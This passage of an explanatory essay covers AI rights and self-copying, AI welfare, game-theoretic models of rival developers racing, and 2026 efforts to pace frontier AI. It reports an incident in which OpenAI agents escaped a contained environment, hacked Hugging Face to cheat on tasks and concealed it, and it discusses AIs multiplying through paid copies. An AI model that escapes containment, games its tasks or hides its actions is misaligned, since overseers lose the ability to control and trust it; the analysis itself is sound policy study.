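Their game treats all AIs as a single player, so it leaves out selection among them. Suppose two property-owning systems each earn 20% a year above their costs. One spends the whole surplus on running more copies of itself, and the other spends only half of its surplus that way. After 20 years the first has grown 38-fold and the second less than sevenfold, even if neither has broken a contract or attacked anyone. A ban on self-copying would prevent this only if it also stopped an AI from paying a human company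 to make the copies.

This is also a problem for their advice on timing. Salib and Goldstein would grant rights as soon as AIs could benefit from them, because they think a weak system with property would still be easy to control. That may be true of one system, but it may not be if the system multiplies for 20 years. Early rights would be safer if the limits on copying were already working.

### If AI systems can be harmed

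The arguments so far treat rights as a means of keeping people safe. If AI systems can suffer, or have other interests that matter for their own sake, denying them protection could also be a serious wrong. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or have robust agency in the near future. They didn't claim that any system already met this description. They recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, look for evidence in their own systems, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern.

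A mistake about whether AI systems can feel could have enormous consequences, because it would apply to every copy. Shulman and Bostrom describe a future in which companies delete digital minds whenever a more profitable version comes out. Vast numbers of minds could then live very short lives despite being capable of long ones. The opposite mistake would also be harmful, since people might give up resources and control to systems that feel nothing.

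In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Long, Sebo and Toni Sims found a moderately strong tension between the two. Developers confine AI systems, watch them, deceive them in tests, change their values and shut them down, which would raise serious ethical questions if the systems had moral status. Long and colleagues called for work that would serve both safety and welfare. Tools for inspecting a model's inner workings might do so if they could reveal distress as well as deception.

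Salib and Goldstein doubt that welfare is a good basis for rights. Philosophers disagree about whether welfare requires consciousness, the ability to feel pleasure and pain, or simply having goals, and scientists disagree about what produces consciousness. People are also reluctant to make sacrifices for the welfare of others, as factory farming shows. Salib and Goldstein would rather judge AIs by their behaviour, and they think property and contract rights might improve AI welfare anyway, since AIs may know better than people what is good for them.

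But that approach would do little for an AI that could suffer and had nothing to sell. Shulman and Bostrom warn that moral claims based on bargaining power come close to "might makes right". A system too weak to threaten anyone might need protection the most and would also be the safest to protect.

### Protections without powers

Some protections for AI systems take very little control away from people. In August 2025, Anthropic let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations in extreme cases. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not promise to act on them. None of this gives a model money, a vote or control over its own copying, and Anthropic can still take a model out of service. Because the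 weights are kept, people could run a model again if they later decided they had wronged it.

Laws against animal cruelty protect animals from some of the worst treatment without giving them any power over their owners. A comparable law for AI could forbid needless harm while letting developers shut down or retrain a system for safety reasons. It would leave humans mostly in control of selection, but it wouldn't give AIs the stake in peace that Salib and Goldstein want them to have.

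Another compromise would be to grant AIs rights that people could withdraw. Salib and Goldstein consider the objection that society might find it very hard to take rights back once AIs were part of everyday life. They reply that if AIs attempted a takeover and failed, people would quickly unite to revoke the rights. This reply assumes that people would notice the attack and survive it. If AIs gained wealth slowly and legally, their customers and business partners might defend their rights. An expiry date would help, because the rights would lapse unless legislators voted to renew them.

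However, AIs have little reason to rely on rights that people can cancel at will, and peace in Salib and Goldstein's game depends on each side trusting the other. A law could reduce this problem by stating in advance what would justify withdrawing an AI's rights, such as copying itself without authorisation, and by letting a court decide whether to withdraw them. It could also place an AI's earnings with a human trustee, who could spend them on the AI's goals but not on more copies of it.

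Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating digital minds that want to preserve human property and privileges, so that most of the digital population would support keeping them. They ask whether it is acceptable to engineer a mind's consent, since many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to be obedient. If minds without this loyalty spread faster, they would also make up a growing share of the population. People would therefore still have to control copying, and inspectors would need a way to count running copies.

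## When rival developers have reason to keep an agreement

A company that limits how its AI agents multiply, or that spends three more months testing them, gives rivals that don't do the same a chance to get ahead. Such precautions would be easier to sustain if rival developers agreed to take them together. But each developer would keep the agreement only if it gained more from keeping it than from breaking it.

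Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, usually describe AI races with one of two games. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers each decide whether to be careful or to go fast. If both are careful, each gets 4. If both go fast, they end up level again but with more dangerous systems, and each gets 2. A careful developer whose rival goes fast gets 0. The two games differ only in what the fast one gets in that case, which is 3 in a stag hunt and 5 in a prisoner's dilemma. These are one developer's payoffs:

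| | Rival is careful | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast, in a stag hunt | 3 | 2 |
| Fast, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Neither developer in this game wants to cheat a careful partner, since going fast would then be worth 3 and being careful would be worth 4. Each fears only being careful alone, which is worth 0. If p is the chance that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 4p on average and going fast is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Being careful is therefore the better choice when p is above two thirds.

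In the prisoner's dilemma, which Salib and Goldstein used to model humans and AIs, each developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by going slow. Reassuring each developer that the other will go slow can be enough in a stag hunt, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs.

### Which game developers are playing

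Researchers disagree about which game best describes competition in AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios for testing language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states value relative power over absolute safety. A state's security is then its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. But this formula has no term for a disaster, so it can't show that racing makes sense for a state that expects one.

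*Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that people who favour racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that view. The paper argues that racing isn't in a country's own interest, because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes opponents more likely to race too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier writers who call the race a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

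Public statements don't show which game developers are in. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote an exchange from January 2026 in which someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Their answers fit both games, because in both, developers do better when all of them are careful than when all of them race. The games differ in whether a company would still pause if it could secretly carry on while the others stopped, and few executives would publicly admit that theirs wouldn't.

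### Penalties and the chance of detection

A penalty can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose going fast brings an expected penalty F, whatever the rival does. Going fast against a careful rival is then worth 5 − F, so if F is above 1, neither developer gains by breaking an agreement that the other keeps. Going fast against a fast rival is worth 2 − F, so if F is above 2, being careful is best whatever the rival does. If F is between 1 and 2, a developer still needs some trust in its rival, because being careful is better only when p, the chance that the rival is careful, is above 2 − F. With an expected penalty of 1.5, p must be above one half.

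The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch every breach, a fine just above 1 makes mutual care stable. If they catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 4 to make mutual care stable, and 8 to make care the best choice in every case. If they catch one in ten, these figures rise to 10 and 20.

But a company can't pay a fine larger than what it has, and a developer can earn at most 5 in this game. Unless the developer has other assets, a fine will stop it from cheating a careful rival only if inspectors catch more than a fifth of breaches.

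### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five things that give a company more reason to cooperate. The first is confidence that others will cooperate, which is p in the example. The other four are each a change in one of the payoffs: a larger gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when everyone goes fast.

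In the stag hunt above, moving any one of these payoffs by 1 in the helpful direction lowers the trust a developer needs from two thirds to one half. For example, a subsidy could raise the payoff for being the only careful developer from 0 to 1. That subsidy wouldn't make an agreement stable in the prisoner's dilemma, because each developer would still gain by cheating a careful rival. Only raising the payoff from mutual care or lowering the payoff from cheating a careful rival can change that. Askell and colleagues therefore consider the stag hunt easier to solve. Any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true.

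All three authors worked at OpenAI. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. Like Boudry and Friederich on aviation, they mainly credited pressure from regulators, courts and customers. They expected this pressure to be weaker for AI.

An industry can supply some of this pressure itself. American nuclear operators, for example, have an organisation that inspects plants and shares good practice. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's equivalent, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose sanctions. Companies that cooperate this way can still compete on everything else.

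### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and can choose any safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

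A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, twice what a team can add to its score by dropping all its precautions:

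| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk in this model, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and μ is large. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With a μ of 4 and an enmity of 0.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

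More surprisingly, information about capabilities can weaken the incentive to take precautions. In this example, two teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions, because a small cut in safety probably wouldn't change who wins. When they know everything about capabilities, the runner-up can work out exactly how far it would have to cut safety to overtake the leader.

Suppose the enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win with a level just under 0.2, and it would rather take a nearly 20% chance of success than let its enemy win. The leader is secure only at 0.3, where the runner-up could overtake only by abandoning all its precautions and would gain nothing. So the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster. A leader that knew it was more than 1 ahead could be completely safe, but on average the danger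 in close races outweighs this benefit.

Every team would gain from an agreement to be safe. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for the teams' average payoff. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4. Each has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a 40% chance of success, so its expected payoff is 0.08. If all five took full precautions, each team's expected payoff would be 0.2. But any team could then do better by cutting its own precautions a little, so this is a five-player prisoner's dilemma.

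### Developers that copy successful rivals

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model calculate their best choice, but real developers may copy what worked for others. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of developers that race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones, so selection acts on developers' habits instead of on AI systems.

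A safe developer gives up some payoff in every round and advances at speed 1. An unsafe one gives up no payoff and advances at a higher speed, v, but risks a setback that wipes out its gains. The first to finish takes a large prize, and developers that finish together share it. In a short race, the prize matters far more than what they earn along the way.

If every developer is unsafe, they reach the prize v times as fast but may lose it to a setback. As a group, they do better by being safe when the risk of a setback is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer that races a safe one takes the whole prize, so others have more reason to copy it. Imitation therefore favours safety only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v).

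If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers take the risk and are better off. Above 78%, they act safely without any rule. In between, they would all gain from acting safely but copy one another's risk-taking. Han and colleagues see a need to regulate short races only in this middle range.

By that standard, regulators should not intervene in a race with a 30% risk of disaster. This odd result follows from counting only the developers' own gains and losses. The thresholds stay the same if the developers share the setback, but the zone that needs regulation is larger if other people would suffer too.

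### Punishments, rewards and pledges

A second study, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models what happens when safe developers can slow down unsafe ones, for instance by reporting them to the authorities or refusing to share research. Punishing them also slows the punisher. In the middle zone, punishment can help even if it slows the punisher as much as the offender. When it stops both completely, it favours safety throughout the zone, because the offender never reaches the prize.

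Punishment that greatly hinders its target and barely hinders the punisher also makes developers act safely in the low-risk zone, where they would have gained by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. Rewards, such as lending staff to a safe rival, don't have this effect, but they usually work less well than punishment in the middle zone. Safe developers that accept rewards without giving any also do better than those that give them. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards while the risk is unknown, and penalties once it is known to be high. If taking the risk could kill bystanders, though, too much caution may be a smaller mistake than too little, even while the risk is unknown.

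Voluntary pledges avoid the need to know the risk in advance. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a third model, in which two developers can promise to be safe before they race. The promise binds only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces punishment. A developer that openly refuses to promise can take any risks without being punished.

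In much of the middle zone, the most successful developers make a conditional pledge. They develop safely if the rival has also pledged, go fast if it hasn't, and punish rivals that break their pledge. A developer that refuses to pledge gains no advantage over them, because they go fast too. In the low-risk zone, developers that openly refuse to pledge do best. When the risk is high, developers act safely even without a pledge.

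The pledges need effective punishment, which can come from the other developer or from an outside institution. When punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheater, some developers pledge and then cheat. Han and colleagues modelled only pledges between two developers. In a group of six, a single refusal might release the other five from a conditional pledge. But not every group needs a pledge. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that the conflict between individual and common interest is much weaker when some developers have far more connections and influence than others.

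### When a disaster would ruin every developer

Several models from 2026 examine disasters that would hurt developers whether or not they had been careful. In one, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match or surpass people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and devotes a larger share to speed as more firms enter. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

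Suppose, using invented numbers, that the winner gains 10 if its AGI works, every firm loses 20 in a disaster, and the chance of disaster is 40% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A firm that lets someone else win has an expected payoff of −8, because the disaster would hit it too. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but each would rather build it than leave it to a rival.

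UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which a firm that credibly commits to going slower should lead its rivals to slow down too. This is more hopeful than the prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that commits alone invites its rival to exploit it. In the model, limits on computing power and other resources always delay AGI, but they can raise the risk if there are only a few firms, because the firms would have spent some of those resources on safety.

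*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. Once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. They can race, or they can advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

Pacing costs a firm some growth in profits, but it costs less if the rival paces too, because the rival's progress takes profits away. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Pacing alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, while pacing together gives up only (1 − g)(α − β). If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, these are 1 and 0.5. The outcome depends on how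 they compare with the effective disaster rate, which summarises the danger over a whole race:

- Below 0.5, both firms race, and they are better off than if both had paced.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above 1, pacing can last but unconditional racing can't.

The middle case works much like a stag hunt. In one example, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to keep both firms racing, although they would do better by pacing together. If they start pacing, the threat that any breach will start a permanent race can keep them pacing without a court or a government.

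Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two limits from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster research also makes racing less dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the net effect never favours racing. In the earlier model, by contrast, safety gains could raise the risk. When the danger is below the lower limit, the firms don't want an agreement, even if the public would, because the model includes only the firms' profits.

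*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons to race: impatience for profits, the danger that a developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between rivals can reduce the last two but not impatience, which could make even a developer without rivals go too fast.

### Hidden progress and distrust

If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it releases a model, a firm that breaks the agreement can build up a lead before its rival reacts, and keep it afterwards. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is between the two limits, pacing can last only if the delay before the rival reacts is short enough. The longest tolerable delay shrinks quickly as the danger falls. With the values above (a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate), lowering the disaster rate by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, cuts the longest tolerable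 delay to about a seventh of its previous length. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by tracking models before release.

Faster news can also do harm if firms distrust each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can't start again, its rival learns of the stop after a random delay, and some firms would never stop. Two firms could agree to stop on the same day, or one could stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news makes stopping first less risky. But it also undermines the plan to stop together, because each firm loses little by continuing until it confirms that the other has stopped.

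In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. The technology is so dangerous that even this little trust can be enough for them to stop. The firms can stop together if news about a rival takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, and one can stop first if it takes less than about 0.56. In between, neither works, and both race until disaster strikes. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make things worse.

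### One winner or many

Agreements are easier to keep if the race has no end. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market often do better than pioneers, and that AI companies may race perpetually to stay ahead. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this section repeats, and each developer stays careful until the other goes fast, then goes fast in every later round. A developer that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. If the chance of another round is always above one third, cheating gives a lower expected total than staying careful.

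In Han and colleagues' simulations, safe developers and those that copy their rival's last move usually do well in long races. In short races, copying doesn't help because the unsafe developer soon wins the prize.

People seem to play conditionally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, a small set of conditional strategies reproduced the participants' behaviour. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had language models play a race game lasting nine rounds on average, and found their strategies more extreme than people's. This difference could matter if governments or companies ask AI systems for advice. In a *GT-HarmBench* scenario about a treaty on autonomous weapons, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted limits.

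Rivals may also be unequal. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two identical players, such as the United States and China, but acknowledges that companies and smaller states may take part too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* distinguishes a frontrunner, which may pause from a position of strength, from a laggard tempted to cut corners. An agreement might therefore have to offer the laggard something extra, such as a share of the benefits.

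### Who bears the harm, and who can see the effort

Suppose that going fast in the prisoner's dilemma also brings a 10% chance of a disaster that causes a loss of 30, which is an expected loss of 3. If only the fast developer suffers the loss, it works like a penalty above 2, so being careful is the best choice whatever the rival does.

If both developers suffer as soon as either goes fast, being careful no longer protects a developer from a reckless rival. Against such a rival, it can expect −3 if it is careful and −1 if it also goes fast. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which being careful is the better choice only if the rival is more likely than not to be careful. If the disaster harms only outsiders, the developers' payoffs don't change, so the dilemma remains unless the law makes them pay for the damage.

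Armstrong and colleagues found that information raises the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes pacing harder, but the two results concern different kinds of information. Developers can use knowledge of a rival's capability to tell when cutting corners would win the race, and they can respond to a breach if they know whether the rival has kept its promise. An agreement would ideally reveal only whether each side had kept its promise, but inspectors who measure how fast a company is advancing will probably also learn how far it has got.

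In Han and colleagues' models, developers can always tell whether a rival was safe in the last round. But real companies choose how much to spend on safety, and Askell and colleagues warn that a vague agreement may leave no clear line between keeping and breaking it. A promise to be careful would be harder for rivals to enforce than a promise about something they can measure, such as the computing power used in a training run.

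## Attempts by companies and lawmakers to slow frontier development together

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk were among the thousands who signed. No leading developer stopped, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, a few months later.

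Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he asks what developers would have done with the extra time, since models then weren't capable of much deception or of acting coherently on their own. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Developers instead wrote safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will need before it goes further. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, TIME reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate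 safeguards in advance, partly because its competitors had made no such promise. Both companies had moved towards the conditional strategies described in the previous section, in which a developer takes precautions only if its rivals do.

### The July letter

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies warned that automated AI research might push progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

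The statement asks for a way to slow development but does not ask anyone to use it yet. It specifies no capability level, date or penalty, which probably helps explain why so many people at rival companies could sign it. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

Signing the statement did not commit the signatories' employers to anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because it helps to create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Such common knowledge has some value in a stag hunt, where a developer holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. He also wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms for coordination themselves, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop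 unilaterally".

### How one country could pace its own developers

A week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, tentatively proposed four ways the United States could start pacing AI development on its own. They wrote for the AI Futures Project, which had recently published a plan for pacing AI internationally. They think the government could already order companies to pace development with almost no preparation, though preparing would make the policy cheaper and more effective.

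The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on inference, which means running finished models for customers. Lifland and colleagues see this as a stopgap.

Their second option lets training continue on a small scale. A company would have to devote a minimum share of its computing power to serving customers, for example 70%, and another share to safety research, for example 25%. Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the split. The company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so it would gain little by using that share to get ahead, and the auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

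Those figures leave 5% for everything else, including training more capable models in private. A company that had been using half its computing power for these purposes would have to cut back to a tenth of its former level. If its total computing power tripled every year, it would return to that level in about two years, or sooner with more efficient algorithms. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimums. One weakness is that any capability advance that slipped into the published work would also reach developers the rule didn't cover.

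The third option is to limit which models companies may use to automate AI research. The suggested limit, which is a best guess, would allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the cycle in which each model helps build a better one. It would also delay when an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

Lifland and colleagues would adopt either the second or the third option, but not both, and would eventually move to the fourth, a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors would estimate how much danger each company was creating, and the government would set a maximum. Companies could then choose how to stay below it, for instance by agreeing to use safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient. Their example of a limit is a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed just below that limit would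 create a risk of about 11% over a year, and four such companies would together create a risk of about 38% if their risks were independent. The government would therefore need a limit for the whole industry as well as for each company.

The fourth option also depends most on the people who run it. Estimates of existential risk are subjective, and Lifland and colleagues concede that this makes the policy more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government. Auditors can measure shares of computing power much more easily, though these are only a rough guide to danger.

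### From OpenAI's pauses to the White House accord

That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, the public model repository. According to Martin, they did it to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed what they were doing. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success.

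Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for calling for a slowdown on 12 September. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. His other reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. By "pacing" Amodei doesn't mean halting development. He means giving companies enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. He proposed three steps:

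- Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

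Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The other two need rivals or governments to act as well.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, endorsed a slower pace in the space of nine hours. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to all four, disagreed, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). Martin thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma and notes that investors added to the pressure, since AI stocks fell after the announcements.

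OpenAI paused again soon afterwards, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds. The two pauses show that a leading company can stop alone for a week or two, but not that it would stop for the months that pacing might need, or merely because a rival had agreed to stop too.

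On 29 September President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor repeats that check, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

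The accord commits several direct rivals to the same controls, but it doesn't limit the speed of development and isn't legally binding. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". That same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, which is a reason to doubt that self-policing will work.

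### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A long delay could harm an agreement between rivals more than a redaction, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pacing only if they learn of a breach soon enough to respond.

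Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers. Anthropic and OpenAI let their evaluators in voluntarily and, unlike a bank, could presumably end the arrangement.

In November the evaluator METR publicly reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lawmakers need this information, but a rival could also use it to decide whether to hurry. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such information about capability can make a close race more dangerous.

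### Amodei's plan for legislation

Amodei published his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. He continues to reject a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose its benefits. He would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Instead he wants legislation built on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh describe what they would involve:

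- **Risk assessment.** A company would assess the risks every time it began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, through a defined procedure.
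- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give outsiders the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic.
- **A speed limit.** A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- **Pacing.** Above certain levels of capability, a company could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

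The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

The effect of the speed limit depends on the length of the wait. If each model has to help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, and a 60-day wait allows six. Lifland and colleagues suggest nine months, which would allow only four generations every three years. A 14-day wait would allow 26 a year, so it would hardly limit anyone until AI development became extraordinarily fast.

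Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself. The Straits Times sees the gap between this and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with competitors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor.

The limit would also need careful drafting, because if it applied only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company could make many small improvements and never trigger it. Anthropic also lets its safety and security teams use a new model during the 14 days. That seems sensible, but some safety work also improves capability, as training on human feedback did, so an outsider would have to check what the teams were doing.

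Anthropic has made some larger sacrifices. It delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. It used the time to strengthen security and, Amodei says, found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse, and began moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, joining dozens who had already moved. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. A six-week delay is significant because the leading American labs are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic's share price still rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a longer delay.

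Amodei expects such steps to spread through what he calls a "race to the top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Selection acts on companies' habits here, as in Han and colleagues' simulations, but the better habit spreads. The embedded evaluators may be an example, since OpenAI brought some in a month after Anthropic did, although Amodei's public call and the White House accord had also put pressure on OpenAI.

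Amodei acknowledges that a company influences its rivals more when it leads, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the added influence does not justify the acceleration. He thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, and that its rivals therefore copy both the race to superintelligence and inadequate precautions. He also points out that Amodei concedes a company can influence its rivals from second place.

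### Whether a joint slowdown is collusion

American antitrust law restricts when competitors can agree to limit what they sell, because customers may then get less and pay more. On 18 September, six days after the chief executives endorsed a slowdown, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that now develops xAI's models. According to the Associated Press, the subscribers claim that the executives' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement.

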